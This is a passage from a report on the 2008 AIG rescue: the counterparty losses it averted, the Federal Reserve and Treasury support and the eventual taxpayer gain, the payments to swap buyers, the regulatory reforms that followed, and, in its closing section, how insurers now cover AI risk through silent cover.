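None of the six banks would have lost more than 8 percent of its equity, so all could have borne the direct loss. But together they would have had to sell 312 billion dollars of assets to return to their earlier ratios of assets to equity. Société Générale had about 30 dollars of assets for each dollar of equity. After losing 7.6 percent of its equity, it would have had to shrink its assets by 7.6 percent, using the proceeds to repay debt. For each dollar that AIG failed to pay it, the bank would have had to sell about 30 dollars of assets.

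The same figures thus support both the claim that the banks could have coped and that the damage would have spread. A bank would have passed on little of its loss if it had accepted having less equity or issued new shares, but if it had sold assets, it would have lowered their price for everyone else who owned them. Suppose that another bank had never dealt with AIG, but such sales reduced the value of one-tenth of its assets by 3 percent. If it also had 30 dollars of assets per dollar of equity, it would lose 9 percent of its equity, more than any bank in the table would have lost directly.

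McDonald and Paulson describe the $312 billion as a back-of-the-envelope figure. It assumes that the banks would recover nothing from AIG's bankruptcy and that all six would respond by selling. But the $11.4 billion shortfall covers only the collateral calls buyers had made by 16 September. AIG handed over $17.7 billion of collateral between the rescue and the end of the year, much of it because the CDOs kept losing value. Without AIG, the banks would have suffered those later losses too.

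Goldman's protection against AIG's default would have covered its shortfall if the sellers could pay, but those sellers would then have taken the loss.

The European banks that used AIG's swaps to reduce their capital requirements would have lost guarantees on another 387 billion dollars of debt. McDonald and Paulson doubt that this would have mattered much, because regulators could have given the banks time to adjust. They also think most firms that had borrowed bonds from AIG would have lost little, since they could have kept the bonds. But AIG's insurance companies still had 69 billion dollars of bonds on loan at the end of August, and if borrowers had rushed to sell them, bond prices could have fallen for everyone.

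### Money market funds, savers and policyholders

AIG had also issued about 20 billion dollars of commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt, and money market funds held much of it. These funds promise savers that they can withdraw a dollar for each dollar they put in. If 2 percent of a fund's assets become worthless, it has only 98 cents for each dollar it owes. Savers who withdraw quickly may still get a full dollar, which leaves even less for the others.

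Lehman's failure did great damage to money market funds, though Lehman had only about $5.7 billion of commercial paper outstanding, less than a third of AIG's amount. This is probably the best evidence that the damage from an AIG bankruptcy would have spread, because savers were already leaving the funds and AIG's much larger default would have followed within a day or two.

The New York Fed's *Actions Related to AIG* describes other groups at risk. State and local governments had lent AIG more than 10 billion dollars. AIG had also sold about 38 billion dollars of guarantees to funds in workplace retirement plans. These funds own bonds but let savers withdraw at a steady value, and the guarantor covers the gap if the bonds are worth less. Without the guarantees, savers' accounts could have lost value just as bond markets were collapsing. McDonald and Paulson cite testimony by Ben Bernanke,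 the Federal Reserve's chairman, that banks had about 50 billion dollars of exposure to AIG through loans, credit lines and derivatives. That total may include some of the swap losses, so adding the two could count some losses twice.

AIG had more than 30 million customers in the United States. Most policyholders would probably have received most of their money in the end, even though many of AIG's life insurers needed new capital. The more immediate danger was that state regulators would take over the insurers and suspend withdrawals and payments on some claims, or that customers would rush to cash in their policies before that happened. The New York Fed also feared that customers would lose confidence in other insurers. In its account, the New York Fed is defending its own decision to lend, and it does not estimate how likely or how large these harms were.

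Uncertainty about who had lost money could have made all of this worse. A lender who had the table above in September 2008 might have kept lending to most banks. But AIG did not name the swap buyers until March 2009, so the lender would have had reason to suspect any large bank of having lost money. Officials knew little more than lenders did. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that the New York Fed had not spoken to European bank supervisors about the effects of an AIG bankruptcy before the Federal Reserve decided to lend.

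### The loan and the later packages

The New York Fed first hoped that private banks would lend AIG 75 billion dollars. Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for the Treasury's main rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), told a House committee that the New York Fed was so confident of a private deal that it made no other plan (*Statement of Neil Barofsky*, 2010). When the banks withdrew, the New York Fed adopted their draft terms and added 10 billion dollars to the loan as a margin of safety.

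AIG could borrow up to 85 billion dollars for two years at 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other, an effective rate of more than 11 percent. It also had to pay 8.5 percent a year on any unused part of the credit line. The government took a 79.9 percent stake in the company and replaced Willumstad as chief executive. AIG pledged most of its assets as collateral. That afternoon, security staff from the New York Fed collected stock certificates for AIG's insurance companies from AIG's headquarters. AIG received its first 14 billion dollars the same evening.

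AIG could not sustain these terms. Interest at 11 percent on the full 85 billion dollars would have exceeded 9 billion dollars a year, while AIG had earned 6.2 billion in 2007. New York Fed officials realised within days that the cost might cause further downgrades, and the government changed the rescue several times.

| Date | Change | Amount, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---:|
| 16 September 2008 | Federal Reserve opens its credit line | 85.0 |
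| 8 October 2008 | Federal Reserve offers cash to AIG's insurers in exchange for bonds | 37.8 |
| 10 November 2008 | Treasury agrees to buy preferred shares in AIG | 40.0 |
| 10 November 2008 | Federal Reserve authorises loans to two new companies, Maiden Lane II and III | 52.5 |
| 10 November 2008 | Federal Reserve reduces its credit line | from 85.0 to 60.0 |
| 2 March 2009 | Treasury promises to buy more preferred shares if AIG needs the money | 29.8 |

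In November the Federal Reserve also cut the interest margin from 8.5 percentage points to 3 and gave AIG five years to repay. In 2009 it agreed to accept stakes in two foreign life insurers, AIA and ALICO, in place of 25 billion dollars that AIG owed on the credit line.

Maiden Lane II dealt with securities lending and Maiden Lane III with the swaps, as the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions* describes. Maiden Lane II bought the lending programme's remaining mortgage securities for 20.5 billion dollars. The New York Fed lent it 19.5 billion, and AIG's insurance subsidiaries agreed to receive the other 1 billion later and to bear the first losses on the securities up to that amount. Maiden Lane III bought CDOs covered by AIG's swaps for 29.3 billion, using a loan of 24.3 billion from the New York Fed and 5 billion from AIG, which would again take the first losses. As a condition of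 selling their CDOs, the banks cancelled the swaps, so AIG no longer had to post collateral on them.

### Why 182.3 billion dollars was not the loss

The famous figure of $182 billion is the sum of the limits that applied after March 2009: $60 billion for the credit line, $52.5 billion for the two Maiden Lane companies and $69.8 billion from the Treasury. It leaves out the October 2008 facility, which AIG had repaid by then. AIG never used all the money at one time. Its borrowing under the credit line peaked at $72 billion, and it used the Treasury's first $40 billion to pay down that loan. The government received claims and shares in exchange for its money, so its gain or loss depended on what it later recovered from them.

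In June 2010 a large loss still looked likely. The Congressional Budget Office forecast that taxpayers would lose 36 billion dollars, although AIG's chief executive told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they would make a profit. That autumn AIG raised 36.7 billion dollars before costs by selling ALICO and shares in AIA. It repaid the last of its credit line in January 2011. The Maiden Lane companies repaid their loans in 2012, and the Treasury sold its last AIG shares that December. The U.S. Treasury reports these final results, in billions of dollars:

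| Form of support | Largest commitment | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Federal Reserve loans to AIG | 35.0 | 6.8 |
| Federal Reserve stakes in AIA and ALICO | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| Maiden Lane II and III | 52.5 | 9.5 |
| Treasury's common shares | 47.5 | 4.1 |
| Treasury's preferred shares | 22.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 182.3 | 22.7 |

The Treasury also says that the government recovered 205 billion dollars. That total is inflated because it counts cancelled commitments as money recovered. For example, the Federal Reserve authorised 52.5 billion for the Maiden Lane companies but lent them only 43.8 billion, and the Treasury's total includes the 8.7 billion that was never lent. The gain of 22.7 billion is not inflated in this way.

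The U.S. Treasury made a profit on AIG's common shares only because of the stake the government had demanded in September 2008 with the Federal Reserve's first loan. According to the notes to the Treasury's *Treasury Sells Its Final Shares of AIG Common Stock* (2012), the government acquired 1.092 billion shares through TARP for 47.5 billion dollars. The other 563 million came from the September 2008 stake, and the Treasury counted their cost as zero. It sold all its shares at an average of 31.18 dollars. At that price, the TARP shares brought in about 34 billion dollars, 13.5 billion less than they had cost, and the others brought in about 17.6 billion.

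### Did taxpayers get a fair price for the risk?

The rescue turned out well, but we can learn little from one outcome about how badly it might have gone. A lender can make money on a loan that was a bad bet. Suppose a 100-dollar loan has a three-in-four chance of returning 112 dollars and a one-in-four chance of returning 40. The lender will probably make a profit of 12 dollars, but the average return is 94 dollars, so someone who makes many such loans will lose money.

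Private lenders evidently thought the risk was high. The banks that discussed a loan in September refused to lend on terms that included an 11 percent rate and ownership of most of the company. Two months later the government was charging AIG much less. The Maiden Lane loans had an even lower rate, 1 percentage point above the interbank rate. If Maiden Lane II had lost 5 percent of what it paid for its securities, AIG's first-loss share would have been gone, and the New York Fed would have borne any further losses. It's hard to imagine a private lender accepting those terms for subprime securities in December 2008, even with a share of any later profit.

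The recovery of the mortgage market also explains much of the gain. McDonald and Paulson compared each security's return with that of an index of similar mortgage debt over the period the Maiden Lane companies held the security. The index typically returned a little over 20 percent. The median security in Maiden Lane III beat its index by 14 percentage points, while the median in Maiden Lane II trailed by 7.

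None of this proves that the government charged too little overall. Private banks may have refused to lend because they were short of cash themselves, whereas a central bank can wait several years for prices to recover. It could reasonably expect some reward for waiting, and it received one. But taxpayers also took a risk that no one else would accept at any price on offer, and we cannot work out from the final profit what that risk was worth.

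The Mercatus Center's *The New York Fed's False Assertion of AIG Bailout Profits* objects in particular to celebrating Maiden Lane III's $6.6 billion gain in isolation. Barofsky had made the same point in 2010. More than half the money that swap buyers received was collateral from AIG, which had paid it partly with the first federal loan and then paid down that loan with TARP money. A profit on Maiden Lane III would have meant little if the Treasury had lost $30 billion on its AIG shares, as it expected in 2010.

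### Why the swap buyers received full value

Maiden Lane III paid the banks the estimated market price of their CDOs, about 48 cents on the dollar, and they kept the collateral that AIG had posted for the rest. They therefore received full face value, or par, for securities that they could have sold for less than half of it. The total was about 62 billion dollars. Some news reports treated this whole sum as a gift to the banks, but McDonald and Paulson's analysis suggests a much smaller benefit:

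| What the banks received | Billions of dollars | Without a rescue |
|---|---:|---|
| Collateral that AIG posted before the rescue | 18.5 | They would have kept it |
| Collateral that AIG posted after the rescue | 16.5 | They would not have received it |
| Price that Maiden Lane III paid for the CDOs | 27.1 | They would have kept the CDOs instead |

After the rescue, AIG posted 17.7 billion dollars in collateral, including collateral on swaps that Maiden Lane III did not take over. McDonald and Paulson treat this as the least that the swaps' buyers gained. The buyers may have gained more, because Maiden Lane III bought CDOs that few others wanted, and because they avoided whatever wider panic AIG's failure would have caused. Almost two-thirds of Maiden Lane III's payments went to foreign banks, including 6.9 billion dollars to Société Générale, and Goldman Sachs received 5.6 billion (AIG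 2009).

In early November 2008, New York Fed officials spent two days telephoning eight of the largest buyers to ask for discounts. UBS offered to give up 2 percent if the others did the same, but they refused. Geithner then agreed to pay in full. A 2 percent discount from every buyer would have saved about $1.2 billion.

Barofsky criticised this effort as weak. The New York Fed had decided to treat all the banks equally, so any one could block a discount for the rest. It told them concessions were voluntary, although it regulated several of them. A few weeks earlier, officials had gathered the heads of nine large banks and persuaded them to accept $125 billion of government capital. Geithner, Bernanke and the banks' chief executives did not join the AIG talks. Equal treatment also ignored how much more some banks had to lose, since Goldman's CDOs were worth about 40 cents on the dollar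 and UBS's about 66.

The New York Fed replied that the banks had a contractual right to full payment, and that it would have been wrong to use its power as a regulator to win a better deal for AIG. It had no intention of letting AIG go bankrupt and thought it unethical to threaten bankruptcy. It also feared that rating agencies would take a forced discount as a sign that the government might not support AIG. Baxter (2010), then the New York Fed's general counsel, presented the deal in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* as part of the work to stabilise the company.

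The French banks were a particular obstacle because the New York Fed understood that their regulator would not allow a discount. The regulator later told Barofsky's office that it had not "slam[med] the door". It thought a discount would break French law, but that an exception was possible if all the buyers agreed and senior officials negotiated openly.

Other evidence suggests that the banks might have accepted less. House Oversight Committee (2012) staff found that AIG had been holding its own talks with swap buyers about a cash settlement. Bienenstock, a bankruptcy lawyer whose firm worked for monolines, testified that their swap buyers, including French institutions, had agreed to large discounts (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). Those discounts are weaker evidence about AIG's swap buyers, though, because the monolines might still have failed, whereas by November 2008 the government had put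 so much money into AIG that its buyers had little to fear.

Barofsky's criticism of the negotiations is convincing, but a tougher approach would have saved only a modest amount. The banks had no reason to accept less than they could expect in a bankruptcy, so they might have given up at most about the 17.7 billion dollars they gained, and realistically less.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by Hank Greenberg, sued the United States in 2011 for about 40 billion dollars, arguing that the government had taken too much when it took a 79.9 percent stake in AIG. In *Starr International v. United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in June 2015 that the Federal Reserve had acted illegally, because the law let it make an emergency loan and charge interest but not take ownership of the borrower. But he awarded no damages,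 because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless.

Both sides appealed. In May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the ruling on the stake without deciding whether the government could lawfully take it. The court held that any such claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, leaving the legal question open. The government, which had sold its last AIG shares in 2012, kept the money it had made from the stake.

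### Were there other ways to deal with AIG?

Baxter told the Congressional Oversight Panel that officials had faced "a binary choice" between a bankruptcy and a loan. The Panel disagreed. It argued that the government could have started work on a private rescue earlier, pressed more banks to take part, or combined public and private money. The government could also have made its help conditional on AIG's creditors accepting less than they were owed. Instead, officials concentrated on Lehman and relied on JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to arrange a private loan for AIG, although both banks stood to benefit if taxpayers paid.

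The Panel pointed to 1998, when the Federal Reserve persuaded private firms to save the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management without public money. But that fund needed far less money than AIG, and its rescuers were not in danger of failing themselves. Geithner also told the Panel that a central banker should not push private firms into deals they did not want.

By the afternoon of 16 September, Baxter's description was close to the truth. AIG had hours left, and the Panel itself acknowledged that the options had narrowed sharply and that a private rescue might have been impossible. The government also could not easily have let AIG fail and helped the victims directly, because the Treasury had little authority to spend money on such help until Congress created TARP on 3 October. An ordinary bankruptcy would have been messy, since no single court or regulator could have dealt with AIG's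 hundreds of companies.

The Panel's case is much stronger for the weeks before and after that day. Willumstad had asked Geithner about a loan in late July, which left time to find out who depended on AIG and prepare terms it could afford. Officials could then have lent enough for a few weeks and made longer support depend on discounts. That might still have failed, because a demand for discounts could have caused another downgrade and more collateral calls. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, officials considered several other options after the first loan, including guarantees and nationalisation. The GAO also found that AIG's credit ratings strongly influenced their decisions.

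The Panel worried about the rescue's effect on future behaviour as well as its financial cost. In 2010 AIG's credit rating was five levels higher than it would have been without government support, and investors had come to expect similar help for other very large firms, which gave them less reason to be careful. The Treasury's figure of 22.7 billion dollars does not include this effect.

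## Which rules changed after 2008, and would they have stopped AIG?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, brought swaps under federal rules and let the Federal Reserve supervise insurance groups whose failure could threaten the financial system. State and international insurance supervisors later added their own rules. Dodd-Frank's swap rules would probably have kept AIGFP's mortgage portfolio much smaller. They would have done nothing about securities lending, which Peirce argues Congress neglected because lawmakers had heard only about swaps.

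### Margin and clearing for swaps

Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act requires swap dealers to register, hold capital and report their trades to databases that regulators can search. It also bars states from treating swaps as insurance, which rules out the plan that New York announced and shelved in 2008.

Many standard swaps must now go through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. If one side fails, the clearing house auctions that side's contracts to other members. Clearing works only for contracts that have a reliable daily price and several firms willing to take them over. For credit default swaps, the American requirement covers certain contracts on standard indices. No clearing house could have handled AIGFP's mortgage swaps, because AIGFP negotiated them one by one and they had no reliable price. In November 2007, two dealers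 valued the same CDO at 55 and 90 cents on the dollar.

The rules for uncleared swaps matter more here. They require two kinds of collateral, which regulators call margin. Variation margin covers the loss to date, and the losing side must hand it over daily, with no threshold. Initial margin is extra collateral that protects the buyer if the seller fails and the price moves further before the buyer can replace the swap. Bank regulators phased in their rules between 2016 and 2022, and the Securities and Exchange Commission applied its own to non-bank dealers in 2021. Title VII remains law in late 2026.

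At the end of 2007, Goldman Sachs and Société Générale together had swaps with AIG covering $35.7 billion, with thresholds of 4 and 8 percent. The table shows what AIG would have owed the two banks, in billions of dollars, if all their CDOs had fallen to the same price and AIG had kept its credit rating.

| Price of the CDOs, as a share of face value | Under AIG's contracts | With no threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
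| 97% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Without thresholds, AIG's senior executives would have learned about the collateral terms after a small fall in prices. A downgrade would also have mattered less, because AIG would have had no thresholds to lose. Dealers must now report any valuation dispute of more than $20 million that they cannot settle quickly, so regulators would have heard within days about the dispute with Goldman Sachs, whose first demand was for $1.8 billion.

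Initial margin might have slowed AIGFP while it was building the portfolio, but variation margin would not have, because prices had not yet fallen. Under the regulators' standard schedule, initial margin is 10 percent of notional for a credit swap with more than five years to run, and 5 percent for one with two to five years. At 10 percent, AIG would have had to set aside about 7.8 billion dollars for its multi-sector swaps. On a billion-dollar swap like the Adirondack one, it would have tied up 100 million to earn at most 3.2 million a year. If borrowing that 100 million cost one percentage point more than the posted securities earned, the difference would have used up almost a third of the fee. For all 527 billion dollars of swaps, the schedule would have required between 26 and 53 billion, or 28 to 55 percent of the group's equity.

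Firms may use an approved model instead of the schedule, which would have let AIGFP avoid the schedule's figure. The model must draw on a period of market stress, but the price of super-senior mortgage slices had never collapsed before 2007. A model that used the available history could easily have produced a much smaller figure than the schedule's.

Margin requirements also don't supply the cash needed to meet them in a crisis. By 16 September 2008 AIG's buyers had called for 33.9 billion dollars of collateral, and stricter terms would have brought some of those calls forward. British pension funds ran short of cash in September 2022 and sold government bonds to meet collateral calls, which pushed bond prices down further. The Bank of England had to buy 19.3 billion pounds of bonds to stop the fall.

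Acharya and Richardson point out in *Is the Insurance Industry Systemically Risky?* that collateral agreed between two firms also fails to account for the risk each trade creates for everyone else. Goldman Sachs could protect itself against AIG without knowing how much protection AIG had sold to Société Générale. A regulator who checks the trade databases should now be able to add up such positions.

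These rules would probably have made AIGFP's mortgage business too expensive to grow so large. If it had grown anyway, the rules would have made AIG run short of cash sooner, perhaps in 2007, when it could still raise money from investors.

### Federal supervision of large insurers

Dodd-Frank abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave its authority over groups like AIG to the Federal Reserve. A group can escape that authority by giving up its savings bank, so Congress also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. If a non-bank company's distress or activities could threaten American financial stability, FSOC can designate it for Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary.

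| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July and September 2013 | FSOC designates AIG, then Prudential Financial |
| December 2014 | FSOC designates MetLife |
| March 2016 | A federal court cancels MetLife's designation |
| September 2017 | FSOC releases AIG |
| October 2018 | FSOC releases Prudential, the last designated insurer |
| December 2019 | New guidance makes designation a last resort |
| November 2023 | FSOC replaces that guidance and makes designation easier |
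| March 2026 | FSOC proposes to return largely to the 2019 approach |

Acharya and Richardson quote the three reasons FSOC gave for designating AIG. AIG's creditors and trading partners could lose money, forced sales of its assets could lower prices for other owners, and customers might not find a replacement for its services. By the time FSOC removed the designation, AIG had sold many businesses and wound down most of AIGFP's portfolio.

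The AIG of 2007 would almost certainly have attracted FSOC's attention. The council's first screen, from 2012, selected companies that had at least 50 billion dollars of assets and met at least one of several other thresholds, such as 20 billion dollars of debt. AIG had more than a trillion dollars of assets and, by Harrington's figures, 163 billion dollars of long-term debt.

It is less clear that the Federal Reserve would have done much about the swaps. It already supervised Citigroup, which still took $50 billion from the Treasury's rescue fund. During AIG's four years as a designated company, it never finished a capital rule for designated insurers. Its supervisors could have asked about collateral terms, but so could the Office of Thrift Supervision's.

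The judge in the MetLife case objected that FSOC had assumed the company was in distress without assessing how likely that was, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in 2018. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, both objections have shaped the proposed guidance.

Treasury staff presented FSOC with possible revisions to its guidance in December 2025, according to regreport.info's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025), and the council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish a proposal. As described in The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026), the proposal would have FSOC first try to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurs, and consider a single firm only if that failed. FSOC would then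 estimate how likely the firm was to get into distress, give it time to fix the problem, and designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs.

FSOC was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At its next meeting, on 29 September, it voted only on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). The 2023 guidance therefore still seems to apply in early October 2026, though the council has voted to propose replacing it. ICI, a trade body for investment funds, has called on the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act (*FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*, 2026).

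A good argument for starting with activities is that restricting AIG alone could have sent buyers to the monolines, which also guaranteed mortgage CDOs. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, said the approach would address risks "at their source" (American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*). But FSOC can only recommend rules for an activity to the agency in charge of it, and in 2005 no agency was in charge of swaps.

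The likelihood test would have worked badly in AIG's case. Acharya and Richardson found that default protection on 20 large insurers cost about 0.2 percent of the covered debt a year before the crisis. If creditors lose 60 percent in a default, that price implies a yearly chance of failure of about one in 300. If AIG's failure would have cost the economy 200 billion dollars, preventing it would have been worth about 670 million dollars a year at those odds, and FSOC might reasonably have decided that strict supervision cost more. From late 2007, when AIG had already sold the swaps, the price of protection rose above 6 percent, which implies a yearly chance of failure of one in ten and a benefit of 20 billion dollars a year.

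In 2010 Congress also required the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, so it can no longer legally lend to a single failing company as it did to AIG in September 2008. That may make creditors more careful, but it also leaves officials with fewer options if the other reforms fail.

### Can an insurer endanger the financial system?

Designation is worthwhile only if an insurer's distress can do serious harm beyond its own customers and creditors. *On the Financial Regulation of Insurance Companies* (Acharya, Biggs and colleagues, 2009), by economists at New York University, argues that it can, and that insurers should pay for the danger in advance. The paper criticises state guaranty funds for charging the surviving insurers after a failure, without regard to how risky each one is, so a reckless insurer pays nothing extra while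 it is taking the risk.

They also proposed that insurers hold full capital against any cover for economy-wide events, such as swaps on top-rated CDO slices. That rule would have stopped AIGFP. It would have had to hold $78 billion of capital against its multi-sector swaps, more than four-fifths of the group's equity, to earn perhaps $250 million a year in fees. But the rule would also end most private cover for disasters like a nuclear attack, another of their examples.

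Acharya and Richardson's later paper gives four reasons why insurers have become more dangerous. Some sell products whose risks do not cancel out, such as savings policies that guarantee a minimum return even if the stock market falls. Many life policies now let customers withdraw their money, and the paper cites an estimate that customers could withdraw 43 percent of the industry's liabilities under extreme stress. AIG and the monolines insured against a national fall in house prices. Insurers have also moved into bank-like businesses such as securities lending.

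The two economists measure the danger by asking how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis. They assume that it needs equity worth 8 percent of its assets:

shortfall = 8% × (debt + equity in the crisis) − equity in the crisis

An insurer with 460 billion dollars of debt and shares worth 40 billion has equity equal to 8 percent of the total. If its shares usually fall by 60 percent when the market crashes, its equity drops to 16 billion. It would then need 38 billion to get back to 8 percent, so its shortfall is 22 billion. A firm whose shares hold up in a crash adds little or nothing. On this measure, insurers accounted for between 25 and 30 percent of the American financial sector's total shortfall in the years after the crisis, while holding 22 to 23 percent of its assets. Their portion of the shortfall had fallen as low as 10 percent around the crisis.

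A second test used the price of protection against each insurer's default. Acharya and Richardson calculated how much that price rose on the worst 5 percent of days for financial firms in the year before July 2007, then checked which insurers came under the most stress over the next year. The table ranks some of the 20 insurers by both results.

| Insurer | Rank before the crisis | Rank by rise in price, July 2007 to June 2008 |
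|---|---:|---:|
| Genworth | 1 | 10 |
| Ambac | 2 | 1 |
| MBIA | 3 | 2 |
| AIG | 4 | 3 |
| Prudential | 7 | 4 |
| Hartford | 10 | 7 |
| MetLife | 16 | 6 |
| Aetna | 18 | 12 |

The measure did well on AIG and the two monolines, which had guaranteed mortgage debt. It did much worse on Genworth and MetLife, so a regulator using it to set charges in 2007 would have charged MetLife almost nothing.

Harrington would object that neither measure separates contagion from a common shock, which hurts many firms directly because they own similar assets. If house prices fall and two insurers lose money on mortgages, their shares will drop together even if neither has harmed the other. In contagion, one firm's trouble harms another, for example through an unpaid debt or a forced sale. The New York economists reply that the cause matters less than the result, because households and businesses suffer whenever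 the financial sector as a whole runs short of capital.

Harrington presents evidence that trouble at insurers has rarely spread. In the early 1990s, customers rushed to withdraw their money from a few life insurers that had bought risky bonds and commercial property, but researchers found no sign that this hurt strong insurers. In 2008, the rating agency A.M. Best confirmed its existing rating in 81 percent of its decisions on property and liability insurers and lowered it in only 4 percent. By July 2009, Hartford and Lincoln had taken $4.35 billion from the Treasury's rescue fund, while the ten largest bank recipients had taken $190 billion. Acharya, Biggs and colleagues count Prudential and Principal among the insurers that needed federal capital, but Harrington reports that both turned it down.

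He also worries that government protection makes customers and creditors less careful. Designation could do this by marking a company as too important to fail. This is plausible, though AIG's creditors were careless long before designation existed.

Harrington disagrees with Acharya and Richardson less than their conclusions suggest. Acharya and Richardson accept that it is hard to show that even large traditional insurers endanger the financial system. Harrington accepts that life insurers are more dangerous than property insurers, because they have less capital for each dollar they owe and their customers can withdraw money. AIG fits this division fairly well, since its property and liability companies stayed sound while its life insurers suffered a run by those who had borrowed their bonds. An insurer's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses. Ambac had 21 billion dollars of assets,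 about 2 percent of AIG's, but when a rating agency downgraded it in January 2008, thousands of the bonds it had insured lost their top ratings too.

### State rules on securities lending and group capital

Starting with the 2008 accounts, state regulators asked insurers for more information about securities lending. Insurers now list the investments they bought with borrowers' cash. If those investments run longer than the loans, insurers must also explain where they would find the cash to repay borrowers. Under these rules, AIG would have had to disclose that it owed tens of billions of dollars within a month and had put most of the money into mortgage and other asset-backed securities.

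A regulator would still have had to object to the programme, and Texas had reviewed it before mid-2007 without major concerns. Capital charges on the investments would have helped little, because nearly all of them were rated AAA. Life insurers then had to hold capital of about 0.4 percent against top-rated bonds. That comes to 80 million dollars on the 20 billion that AIG Annuity had received from borrowers, and the company lost 7.1 billion.

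In 2020 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted two tools for supervising whole insurance groups, and it expects states to have both in law from 2026. One of them, the liquidity stress test, applies to large life insurance groups, including those with substantial securities lending. Each group estimates how much cash it would have to pay out under stress, over periods from 30 days to a year, and which assets it would sell to raise that cash. Of all the reforms, this test comes closest to addressing AIG's problem. Borrowers demanded 24 billion dollars in less than three weeks of September 2008. At the end of 2007, AIG had kept 16 percent of their cash in short-term investments. At that ratio, it would have held about 11 billion dollars in such investments against the 69 billion dollars of loans outstanding in August 2008. A test that assumed most borrowers would leave would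 have revealed the gap. But the test sets no minimum amount of cash, so AIG's regulators would have had to act on the result.

The group capital calculation adds up the capital that every company in a group has and needs, including companies that are not insurers. It would have covered AIGFP and the life insurers together, a view no American regulator had in 2007. But for a financial company with no capital rule of its own, the capital charge generally depends on revenue, and AIGFP's mortgage swaps brought in little revenue compared with what they could lose. Even a charge of one-tenth of $250 million in annual fees would have been only $25 million. A dealer like AIGFP would now have its own capital rule under Title VII, which should give a more sensible figure. The calculation is also only a guide for supervisors, who don't have to intervene when the result is low.

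The Federal Insurance Office, a Treasury unit created by Dodd-Frank, took AIG's failure as proof that someone must supervise the whole group. Peirce disagrees, because AIG already had many regulators and they had not kept it out of trouble. That is a good argument against reforms that only add another regulator to watch the company. But a rule requiring AIG to keep enough cash to repay departing securities borrowers would have limited what it could do with their money.

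### International standards

International regulators also tried naming dangerous insurers, then stopped. From 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published a list that included AIG, MetLife and Prudential. In 2019 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted a different approach, the Holistic Framework, and in 2022 the board dropped the list. Under the framework, supervisors collect data from large insurers every year, look for risky activities across the industry, and should have powers to demand action when they find them. The framework might have drawn attention to AIG's lending and swaps together. As with FSOC's activities-based approach, the result depends on whether a national supervisor uses its powers.

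The same association adopted its Insurance Capital Standard in December 2024 for insurance groups that operate in many countries, as AIG did. Under the standard, a group should have enough capital to survive a year so bad that it happens only once in 200 years. The standard has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it. The United States plans to use its own method, which builds on the group capital calculation, and the association has accepted that this method can produce comparable results.

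Because the standard uses market-based values, it would have reflected the 11.5 billion dollars by which AIG marked down its swaps in 2007. Before prices fell, the capital required would have depended on how supervisors estimated a one-in-200-year loss. AIG had designed its swaps so that its own model showed no default losses with 99.85 percent confidence, and a one-in-200-year standard requires only 99.5 percent. A supervisor who trusted that model would have required no capital against defaults on the swaps.

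## Who insures AI losses now, and how could one failure trigger thousands of claims?

Insurers already cover a good deal of AI risk, mostly without having decided to. A company that uses an AI system to answer customers or write software usually relies on ordinary business policies, many of which predate such systems. If a policy is broadly worded and has no AI exclusion, the insurer may have to pay when the system causes harm. Cover for AI losses under policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it is called silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

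Silent cover brings the insurer no premium for the risk, and the customer can't be sure that the insurer will pay. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that silent cover could lead to disputes over claims, including cyber and professional liability claims. Insurers also know little about how much of this risk they carry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2025 survey of 144 market participants by the trade association for Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The association found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

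In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suspect that insurers are too relaxed about AI risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature way of governing AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions, such as moving money, with little human oversight. The surveys covered different companies, and underwriters may have turned away careless applicants, so the real gap may be smaller. The lead author and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance.

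Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread through companies' networks and caused losses under policies that did not mention such attacks. Lloyd's then required insurers to state by 2020 whether their property policies covered cyber losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem will be harder to solve for AI, because AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool used to cause it, or just part of the background.

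### The exclusions of 2026

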